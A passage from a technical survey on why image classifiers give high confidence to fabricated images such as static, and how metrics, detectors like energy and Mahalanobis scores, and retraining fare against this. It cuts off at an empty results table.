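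Fooling images are errors at the top of the ranking, so weighting those errors heavily isn't obviously a fault in this kind of test. A bigger limitation is that AURC treats all errors as equal. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same places in the ranking get the same AURC, however serious the errors are. An age check that passes a child as an adult could get the same score as one that turns an adult away. Li and colleagues' own summary measure, DS-F1, uses two thresholds, one for unfamiliar images and one for doubtful labels. It uses the pair that works best on the evaluation data itself, so it gives an upper limit on what a deployed system could achieve with those scores.

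### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) answers the question of whether confidence matches accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. To calculate ECE, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in the bin / all images) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

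Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy, and accuracy can't be measured on a picture of static because it has no correct label. An ordinary ECE therefore leaves fabricated images out. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, but ImageNet consists of photographs, so the result is not evidence about static.

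A tester could include fabricated images in the expected calibration error (ECE) by counting every label the classifier gives them as wrong. If they make up 1% of the images and the classifier labels them with 97% confidence, they can add at most 0.01 × 0.97, or about 0.01, to ECE. A classifier that is nearly certain about every image of static could therefore still have a low ECE.

Fabricated images can even improve ECE when they are all counted as wrong. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 97% on 9,900 real images, all in the top bin, and gets 98% of them right. It is slightly underconfident, and its ECE is 0.01. Adding 100 fabricated images, each classified with 97% confidence and counted as wrong, lowers the accuracy in the bin to 97.02%. The average confidence is still 97%, so ECE falls to 0.0002.

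*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin. This metric doesn't help here because the fabricated images share their bin with thousands of real ones. ECE calculated on the fabricated images alone is just their average confidence.

### How many images are enough

If none of n images causes a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

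upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier has no failures on 50 images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were 5.8%, the probability of no failures in 50 images would be 0.942 to the power 50, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that probability lower. A bound below 1% takes 299 images without a failure, and a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995.

When there are some failures, the bound is similarly the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Statistical software calculates it as the Clopper-Pearson bound. For 60 failures in 200 images, it is about 36%. The two-sided 95% range is about 24% to 37%, so a second detector with an FPR95 of 27% on its own 200 images isn't clearly better.

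Like the bound for a fixed set of noise images, these hold only for images drawn independently and in the same way, so they don't limit what a search can find.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one also weakens the bound. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size on a classifier of small photographs, and divided the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With that correction, no failures in 50 images would give a bound of about 16% instead of 5.8%.

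Gogulapati also keeps three numbers apart that are easy to confuse: the required error rate, the upper bound that shows whether a rule meets it, and the error rate observed in the final test. With a requirement of 5% and 1,000 images for setting the threshold, the best rule accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of them wrong. With only 250 images, two of the five scores had no threshold whose bound was below 5%. They may have met the requirement, but 250 images were too few to show it. (If a rule accepts nothing, its error rate is undefined, and reporting it as zero would make a useless system look perfect.)

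The threshold is also an estimate. A threshold set to accept 95% of 1,000 real images will typically accept between 93.5% and 96.5% of new ones, and with 100 images the range is roughly three times as wide. The tester can account for this uncertainty by resampling. Each round draws new sets of the same size from the existing images, with repeats allowed, then resets the threshold and recalculates FPR95 or AUROC. De la Jara and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds. The middle 95% of the results forms a range that accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not for kinds of image that the test left out.

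### The minimum a report must state

A reader needs the following to check a result or compare it with another:

- The exact version of the classifier and detector, how the software resizes or compresses images, and the numerical precision of the scores.
- How many fabricated images of each kind there were, how the tester made or chose them, and how many people could name what they showed. For a search, this includes the method, the starting image, the query budget and the confidence that counted as success.
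- The shares of fabricated and real images above each stated confidence, with a separate row for every kind.
- Which real images set the threshold, how many there were, and what share of new real images it accepted. The report should also say which fabricated images, if any, helped to tune the detector.
- FPR95 for each kind as a count and a range, such as "60 of 200 accepted, 30%, range 24% to 37%", with a statement that the 95% refers to real images accepted. AUROC is optional, but it also needs a row for each kind.
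- The precision of rejections at a stated share of fabricated images in traffic, and the number of real images rejected per 10,000.
- The classifier's accuracy on real images, both on all of them and on those the detector accepts.

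## Finding out why the classifier is confident

A test can show that a classifier is 99% confident about an image of static without showing why, and a fix for the wrong cause may not help. Researchers have solid evidence for four of the proposed explanations: training leaves the network relying on a few cues, the network's arithmetic makes scores grow far from the training data, very different images produce the same internal features, or the network counts familiar features and barely reacts to unfamiliar ones. These explanations overlap, so more than one may apply to the same network.

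Several of the tests below use the activations of the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant.

### Training rewards a few distinguishing cues

Training penalises a network only for giving the right label too little probability. If bamboo is enough to separate pandas from the other 999 categories, learning what a panda's face looks like barely reduces the penalty. A fabricated image then needs only bamboo to be classified confidently as a panda.

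The clearest evidence of what a classifier relies on comes from planting a cue in its training images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added one pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, at a position that revealed the label. A ResNet made no errors on these training images, but it got 73.8% of digits wrong without the extra pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, and the test images paired textures and digits at random. The error rate was 87.8%. A network that used only the texture would get about 90% wrong, so this one had learned almost nothing about the shapes of digits.

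Ordinary photographs have no planted cue, so the tester has to look for one. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this by deleting pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least, until only a small part of the photograph is left. This is roughly SPOOF in reverse, except that every surviving pixel keeps its original colour. They kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels.

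| Who classified the images | Whole photographs | The 5% that the program kept | A random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

The networks had trained only on whole photographs, and their average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Chance is 10%. The human figure comes from just four people, who each saw the same 100 images, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. (The 94% for whole photographs is from an earlier, separate test.)

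On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. Those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were sky.

A photograph with 95% of its pixels masked is itself a fabricated input, so these results show that the remaining 5% is enough for the network to classify the image, but not that the network doesn't use the other pixels when it classifies the whole picture. The program also chose which pixels to keep by querying a single network. A second ResNet18, differing only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of the first network's masked images correctly, so most of the pixel selections are specific to the first network.

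Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants nevertheless contain real regularities of the data, because new networks trained only on remnants correctly classified 92% to 95% of the remnants of test photographs, depending on the type of network. But the program selected pixels to preserve the first network's label, so the pattern of gaps may carry that label, and a new network could learn to use it. Their control, which used random 5% subsets that no classifier had helped to choose, is better evidence. New networks trained and tested on these subsets still got 50% to 54% right, so even 51 scattered pixels narrow down the answer considerably.

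A tester can run the deletion on real photographs that the classifier labels correctly, then ask people to name what is left. If the classifier stays confident when nobody can name what is left, the weakness exists even without fabricated images. As a control, the tester can delete the same number of pixels at random.

### Scores grow with distance from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of networks will classify nearly any input with almost 100% confidence if the input is multiplied by a large enough number. The theorem covers networks whose only non-linear steps are ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), a variant called leaky ReLU, and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers). These networks can also include convolutions, fully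 connected layers, skip connections and average pooling, because those are linear.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within one region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

logit k = (weights of label k in this region) · input + constant k

Multiplying any input x by a growing factor α moves it outward in a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line can't re-enter one it has left, so the input eventually stays in a single region. The weights are fixed there, so one label's lead over another grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same size and become negligible. As the lead keeps growing, the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

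The theorem assumes only that no two labels have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a trained network. The result holds for "almost any" x rather than every x, because two labels can tie for the fastest growth in rare directions. An input of all zeros is also an exception, since multiplying it changes nothing.

A classifier with two labels and a single number x as its input shows the effect. Let the logits be 2x and x. The lead is x, so the confidence for positive x is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

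| x | Logits | Confidence in the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 99.995% |

If every training example lay between −1 and 1, nothing in the data would justify greater certainty at 10 than at 1. The classifier is more certain at 10 only because it extends a straight line beyond the training data. With logits of x + 3 and x, confidence stays at 95.3% however large x gets, because both logits have the same weight and so don't meet the condition.

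Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant before softmax, doesn't help. Dividing by 10 only moves the 99.995% confidence from x = 10 to x = 100. Softmax alone doesn't cause the problem either. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps around the training examples gives every label nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those examples.

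It is less clear how much of this applies to pictures, because a pixel value can't exceed its maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the results were no longer valid images. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. But the theorem doesn't predict this, since an image with its values cut off is no longer a multiple of the original. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values were cut to the maximum, so a typical noise image in the CIFAR-10 test was nearly white with scattered specks.

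An input doesn't have to be far from the training data to get high confidence. A gradient search that started from blurred noise and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised average confidence to practically 100% for all four classifiers tested.

Transformers don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input, so the logits are not straight-line functions of the pixels. Layer normalisation rescales each list of activations to a standard spread, which cancels most of the effect of scaling the input. Where it comes just before the last layer, as in ViT-B/16, it also limits how large the logits can get. Static and patterns still fool ViT-B/16, whose limit must be high enough to allow high confidence on real photographs. The searches against OpenCLIP and DINOv3 also succeeded with cosine similarity as the score,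 which ignores embedding length and can't exceed 1. Fooling a network therefore doesn't require a score that can grow without limit, though such growth may contribute in older convolutional networks.

To measure how much the size of the activations contributes to confidence, the tester can compare the length of the activation list (the square root of the sum of its squares) for fooling images and real photographs. If the fooling images have longer lists, the tester shrinks them to the typical length for photographs and recalculates the confidence. Suppose a fooling image has activations twice as long as usual, and one label scores 12 points higher than each of 999 equal rivals, which gives a confidence of 99.4%. Halving the activations reduces the lead to 6, if the constants added to the scores are negligible, and confidence falls to 28.8%. Most of the original confidence therefore came from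 the size of the activations. If confidence had stayed at 99%, their direction would have been responsible.

### Different images produce the same internal features

An ImageNet classifier typically reduces 150,528 colour values to 1,000 logits, so many pictures must share the same logits. Ideally, these pictures would look alike to people, like photographs of the same dog in slightly different light. But if static also produces the same internal features as a photograph of a dog, the classifier will give both the same confidence.

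In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated model metamers, which are images whose activations at a chosen stage of a network match those of a real photograph. They started from white noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce the difference in activations. Later stages receive only the output of the matched stage, so they match too, as does the final label. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the activations of the two images matched much more closely than those of random pairs of photographs.

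They made metamers for ten standard image networks, some trained on very large collections, and asked about 20 people per experiment to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early stages. Their accuracy fell nearly to chance, about 6%, for metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two networks trained on artistically restyled photographs to make them rely less on texture, which suggests that a preference for texture isn't the cause.

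Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 network stages, the average recognition rate among other networks closely followed the human rate. Much of what a network ignores is therefore particular to that network. This doesn't make it safe to replace human viewers with a second network, because the correlation is between averages over many images and about 28 networks.

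Jacobsen and colleagues instead used pictures that people recognise easily. They built a network that keeps all the information in an image, so it can be run backwards. It outputs as many numbers as it takes in, but classifies using only the first 1,000, which serve as the logits. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first, so all 1,000 class probabilities matched those of the first. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as ordinary networks of its time (29.5% errors, compared with 28.7% for VGG19). A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an unmodified ResNet-152.

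They trace this to the training penalty, which rewards useful information in the logits but doesn't depend on how much remains in the numbers that the classification ignores. A second classifier they trained on the ignored numbers was even more accurate than the original, so those numbers held enough information to tell the pictures apart.

The search method affects how serious the problem looks. Feather and colleagues found that a preference for smooth images made the metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a search without gradients found images that differed more from the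 original photograph than metamers do, yet other networks recognised them far better. An unrecognisable metamer proves that the network treats some static like a photograph, but not that most images sharing those features are static.

Training against adversarial examples made metamers more recognisable in Feather and colleagues' experiments, though not fully recognisable. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that such training can make a network more likely to keep its label when a small change turns the picture into something else. These results are compatible because training a network to ignore all changes below a certain size removes some harmful blind spots but creates new ones where such small changes matter.

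Most searches for fooling images probably don't succeed by finding images that share features with real photographs of the label. Bendale and Boult found that the scores of fooling images tend to be far from the typical pattern for their label, and the SPOOK images for OpenCLIP matched their captions better than real photographs did. A search for high confidence doesn't necessarily stop at the level real photographs reach. The tester can check for shared features by comparing a fooling image's activations, stage by stage, with those of real photographs that got the same label. If, from some stage onward, the fooling image's activations are as close to those of the photographs as the photographs' are to one another, the network has lost the difference by that stage, and a detector that uses only later stages can't recover it.

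### Familiar features count, and unfamiliar ones barely register

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) try to explain why a very simple detector works, one that rejects an image if its highest logit is low. They propose that it succeeds because a new object lacks the features the network has learned, not because the network detects anything new. Most learned features activate more strongly when a particular pattern is present. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of them, so every logit tends to be lower.

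In one of their networks, trained on six categories of small photographs, an image from a known category produced about ten activations above 1, and an image from a new category about six. They then took photographs in which people had outlined the objects, blurred each object inside its outline, and noted which activations fell, since those must depend at least partly on the object. Next, they gave the network 857 photographs of new kinds of object and calculated which activations had lowered the logit. In the photograph that the detector ranked as most novel, the top logit was about 7.5 below the usual level, and 6.2 of that came from missing familiar features. Missing features also accounted for nearly all the variation between photographs.

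If the hypothesis is right that the detector responds to missing features, hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects did reduce the detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. Training on 80 additional categories should produce more specific features and so improve detection, and AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. The highest logit should also beat Mahalanobis distance, which weighs all activations whether or not they matter for the label. It did on all five test sets, for instance by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But this last prediction doesn't seem to hold for every kind of network. The networks tested were all convolutional, and Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best result on NINCO from Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer.

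If the hypothesis holds for fabricated images, a search only has to add familiar features, because little in the rest of the picture will count against the label. This fits the 2014 finding that removing copies of a repeated motif often lowered confidence slightly. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that raising a logit by search would be very easy, but they didn't try it or test images of static. They also point out that a photograph of a familiar object beside a strange one should get a high score, leaving the strange object undetected.

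Missing features can lower the highest logit without lowering confidence. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so it stays the same if they all fall by the same amount.

This account and the theorem about growing scores suggest opposite patterns. If familiarity drives confidence, the most dangerous new objects are those that closely resemble known ones, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. If scores grow with distance, the strangest inputs should be the most dangerous. Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks show both patterns. Their digit classifier averaged 82% confidence on handwritten letters and 46% on blurred noise, as familiarity would predict, but their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 74% on photographs of classrooms and 83% on the noise. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't confirm the theorem, because the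 noise stayed within the normal range of pixel values, but it is hard to explain by familiarity alone.

A direct test is to make two edited versions of photographs that show an object from the classifier's label list. One version adds a strange object beside the listed one, and the other has a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. If the top logit falls equally in both, the drop comes from hiding that part of the photograph, not from the strange object.

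### Choosing between the explanations

To help find out why the classifier is confident, the tester compares the length and direction of the last hidden activations for the fooling images with those for new photographs that receive the same labels. Unusually long activations suggest growing scores. Activations with the usual length and direction suggest shared internal features. Short activations, with a low top logit but high confidence, suggest that familiar features are missing and that softmax has hidden their absence. In a transformer with layer normalisation before the last layer, the length hardly varies, so only the direction is informative.

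Plain noise that gets high confidence and static produced by a 50,000-query search may fool the same network for different reasons, so each kind of image needs to be diagnosed separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few cues suffice | Delete most pixels of correctly labelled photographs and ask people to name the rest | Confidence survives on remnants that nobody can name | Confidence falls about when people stop recognising the object |
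| Scores grow far from the data | Shrink the activations to the length typical of photographs | Confidence collapses | Confidence hardly changes, or the activations were no longer than usual |
| Different images share internal features | Compare activations with those of photographs that got the same label, stage by stage | From some stage on, the image is as close to the photographs as they are to one another | The image stays far from them up to the last hidden layer |
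| Unfamiliar features barely register | Add a strange object beside a listed one, with a grey patch as the control | The top logit falls no more than with the patch | The strange object lowers it clearly more |

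## Testing detectors and retraining as remedies

A detector can use any difference between fooling images and real photographs inside the network, without changing the classifier. If the network discards that difference, the classifier has to be retrained. Detectors are easier to try, because fitting one takes little more than running real photographs through the trained network. Both remedies have worked in some tests and failed in others, sometimes on the same network.

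### Four detector scores

The simplest familiarity score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's own confidence:

score = largest of the K softmax probabilities

As in the lion example, the highest softmax probability is 99.66% both for logits of 8, 2 and 1 and for logits of −92, −98 and −99, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two cases.

Energy keeps the sum that softmax divides by:

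energy = −log[exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

With the natural logarithm, logits of 8, 2 and 1 give an energy of −8.0, and logits of −92, −98 and −99 give an energy of 92.0. Lower energy means a more familiar image, so the familiarity score is the energy with its sign reversed. A threshold of zero on that score would accept the first image and reject the second.

Energy is usually close to the negative of the largest logit, but many moderate logits together can also make it low. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives one label a logit of 8 and the other 999 a logit of 0. Its confidence is 75% and its energy is −8.3. If it gives all 1,000 labels a logit of 2 for another image, its confidence is 0.1% but its energy is −8.9, so the second image counts as more familiar when judged by energy. It is also easy to search for images that fool an energy-based detector, because raising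 the target label's logit lowers the energy.

Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and uses the features, meaning the activations of the last hidden layer. From the training photographs, the tester calculates the average feature list for each label and a covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies around its label's average and which activations vary together. For an image with features f,

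distance to label c = (f − average of c)ᵀ × (inverse of the covariance matrix) × (f − average of c)

score = −(the smallest of these distances)

The inverse covariance gives heavy weight to departures in directions where photographs hardly vary. Suppose a network has just two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An image 3 above the lion average on only the first activation has a distance of (3/3)², or 1, while an image 3 above it on only the second has a distance of (3/0.5)², or 36. The ordinary distance would be the same for both images.

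A nearest-neighbour detector compares the image with individual training photographs. It scales every feature list to length 1 and finds the k-th closest photograph, where k might be 50:

score = −(distance from the image's scaled features to those of its k-th nearest photograph)

This detector makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, but it needs a lot of storage. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so keeping them for all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs takes over 10 gigabytes, and testers often keep a sample instead. The scaling also discards the overall size of the activations. An image with activations of 6 and 8 gets the same score as one with 3 and 4, so the detector can't reject an image for having unusually large activations.

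### How the detectors rank

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5. The project's online leaderboard is the place to look for newer ones. The table gives the AUROC (the ranking measure for which 50% is chance) for the four scores and for ASH. ASH deletes many of an image's activations in the network's late layers and adjusts the rest before scoring the image. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50.

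| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

ASH is the best of the five methods on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark. They tuned each one on separate validation images, so tuning on the test data doesn't explain the reversal. Plain softmax confidence, the oldest method here, is within about two points of ASH on the near ImageNet images.

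Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance on those images, yet it was the best detector on NINCO, half of the near group here, when Bitterwolf and colleagues used a vision transformer. The network evidently matters at least as much as the formula, and a detector's rank on one network is a poor guide to its rank on another.

The test images also limit the near ImageNet scores. The other half of the group is the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and 41.6% of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked in it showed a listed object. A detector that treated such images like any ImageNet photograph and ranked all the others correctly would score only about 79% on that set.

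The main limitation of these benchmarks for testing with fabricated inputs is that they contain no static or searched images, even in the far groups.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which blurred, restyled or otherwise altered pictures of listed objects count as familiar. Every current approach had serious difficulty with it. A detector may therefore do well on the standard benchmark partly by rejecting anything that looks odd, including a blurry picture of a dog that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

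### Whether these scores can work at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas won't solve the problem. (This Li is not the Li of *From Misclassifications to Outliers*.) Softmax and energy measure how strongly the network favours its labels, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data, and training a network only to tell its own labels apart doesn't require it to learn that difference.

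A ResNet-18 trained to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then given images of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

The mismatch can also make detectors reject images they should accept. Many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects, so the classifier rightly divides its confidence among several labels, and a confidence-based detector tends to reject them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unlisted objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

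Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs to find out how much of the error a better formula could remove. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar photographs. Even with them, the classifier made errors, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error was more than 5% for the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

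Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a given test set, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one test set made the detector worse on others. Lee and Kang's linear detector, which had mostly learned to recognise one dataset, had the same problem.

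The evidence for the mismatch is good, but "irreducible" is too strong. It describes the error that remains for a linear classifier using the last layer's features. A detector with a curved boundary might do better, and so might one that uses earlier layers, where the difference may still be present. Detectors can also be useful despite the mismatch. Training doesn't require a network to separate dogs from trucks, but if the network happens to do so, the detector works, and many of the AUROCs in OpenOOD are around 90%. The argument does mean that we can't assume a detector that rejects one unfamiliar kind of image will reject another.

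Scores based on logits did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, which Li and colleagues treat as overconfidence. But as Bitterwolf and colleagues noted, those photographs often show a zebra, which is one of ImageNet's classes. Some of the confidence is therefore correct, which weakens the example. The synthetic stripes in the unit tests for detectors are clearer evidence of the same weakness.

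Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model might be harder to fool if it also estimated how probable an image is, because software could then discount the label when the image is improbable. Li and colleagues object that a better model of familiar images can be a worse detector of unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates numbers closer to 0 as more familiar, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates lower numbers as more familiar and gets about 92%. The perfect model does worse because it rates numbers like −3 as unfamiliar, although such numbers are nearly always familiar.

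The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, also failed badly at detecting photographs from the Textures dataset. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

### Large changes that leave the label intact

Borji tested detectors on images made by search. The search starts from a photograph that the network labels correctly and works like gradient ascent with one extra rule:

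1. Shift every colour value slightly in the direction that makes the correct label more probable.
2. If the image is still closer to the original than a set minimum distance, push it out to that distance.
3. Repeat, usually 60 times.

Ordinary adversarial examples stay within a maximum distance of the original image and change its label, whereas these inputs must be at least a minimum distance away and keep the label. At the largest setting, 16, the change averages about 0.29 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures look like coloured noise, but the network still gives them the original label with almost 100% confidence. At that strength they are fooling images, even though each one started as a photograph.

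Borji ran the main experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-18 and repeated them with a small vision transformer. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of unaltered photographs not used to fit it. The human viewers saw only the images made for ResNet-18.

| Size of the change | People who named the object | Flagged by softmax or energy, either network | Flagged by Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | Flagged by Mahalanobis, small transformer |
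|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 100% | 14% |
| 5 | 63% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| 16 | 8% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The softmax and energy detectors flag nothing because the search raises the quantity they measure. The energy detector would have rejected static that received low logits, but the search doesn't produce such static.

On ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector already catches 100% of the altered pictures at the smallest change, compared with 70% of photographs of house numbers. People can still name 88% of the pictures at that level, so the detector is responding to the alteration and not to the loss of a recognisable object. That may be acceptable for catching tampering, but the detector could also flag good pictures from a camera that sometimes adds unusual noise.

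The result also depends on the network. On the small transformer, Mahalanobis distance flagged 50% of the images with changes of size 16 and, in a separate run, 43% of those with changes of size about 12. This transformer has only 1.8 million parameters and labels 83.2% of unaltered test photographs correctly, so these figures are weak evidence about large transformers. With ResNet-152 on ten ImageNet categories, Mahalanobis distance again flagged nearly all the images, and the other two scores flagged none. A nearest-neighbour detector that used cosine similarity flagged none of the ResNet-18 images, because their features still pointed in much the same direction as those of training photographs.

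When the search took the detector into account, Mahalanobis detection fell to 0%.

Measuring calibration does not help either. Expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, was close to zero on the ResNet-18 images because Borji counted the original label as correct. If a tester instead counted every label on an unrecognisable picture as wrong, the error on the most heavily changed images would be close to 100%. The human figures matter because the choice between these scoring methods depends on what people can see.

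Those figures come from a pilot with five people and 260 judgements. Only 12 judgements were on ResNet-18 images with the largest change, and one was correct. The 95% range for that accuracy is zero to 25%. People chose "cannot tell" for 83% of these images, which is stronger evidence that they recognised nothing than a low score in a forced choice would be. They recognised only 85% of the unaltered photographs, which are 32 pixels wide.

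People found pictures with random noise of the same size about as hard to recognise. They named 5% of the noisy pictures at the largest setting, and at a size of 5 they named 50% of the noisy pictures and 63% of the searched ones. There were too few judgements for either difference to be clear. The size of the change could therefore explain why people fail, while the search explains why the network doesn't.

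Borji also measured how closely the texture and edges of the images matched the originals. By a size of 5, texture similarity had fallen to zero, but the edge-matching score was still 0.45, where 1 would mean identical edges. A vision transformer kept the label less often than a second convolutional network, by 8 to 11 percentage points at every size from 2.5 up. Vision transformers tend to rely more on shape, so the transformer should have done better if the label depended on the remaining edges. The label seems to depend instead on details specific to the network used to make the images. At a size of 12, VGG-11 kept the label for half of the images made with ResNet-18, but the two convolutional networks kept it for only 13% and 16% of those made with the transformer.

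The search still succeeded at least 99% of the time against three defences designed for ordinary adversarial examples: compressing the picture as a JPEG, randomly resizing it, and training the network on adversarial examples. Adversarial training helped the network resist 45% of ordinary attacks, but the network correctly labelled only 74% of a set of unaltered photographs, compared with 100% for the undefended network.

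### Retraining with a class for fooling images

The obvious way to retrain a network is to add the images that fool it to the training set under a new label, such as "fooling image", and train again. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2014 on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, with opposite results.

For digits, they began with 6,000 CPPN patterns, about as many as there are examples of each digit. They trained a new LeNet, searched for images that fooled it, added 1,000 of those to the training data, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. For some of these networks, the table gives the median confidence that the search reached and the error on real digits.

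| Network | Training images | Median confidence in new fooling images | Error on real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 60,000 | 99.99% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 66,000 | 97.42% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 68,000 | 72.52% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 69,000 | 97.55% | 0.96% |
| 7 | 71,000 | 76.13% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 72,000 | 99.96% | 1.01% |
| 15 | 79,000 | 99.15% | 0.95% |

Retraining did not reduce accuracy or give lasting protection, even though about a quarter of the training images were fooling images by the end. Someone who stopped at the fourth network might have reported slow but real progress, yet the fifth network was as easy to fool as the second.

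Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns to ImageNet, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary category, and trained a new AlexNet for ten days. After this single round, the median confidence for new CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without this heavy weighting toward the patterns did not prevent fooling.

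Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it is easier to learn to tell CPPN patterns from photographs than from digits. Their next test supports this. They gave the new network 70 of the recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class. The network had apparently learned to recognise a drawing style, whether or not the drawing showed anything. This may not matter for a classifier that will only receive photographs, but one that has to label cartoons could mislabel many that it would otherwise get right.

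Gupta and colleagues repeated this approach in 2025 with three networks. They retrained each one on 10,000 of its own fooling images, then ran each search again. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
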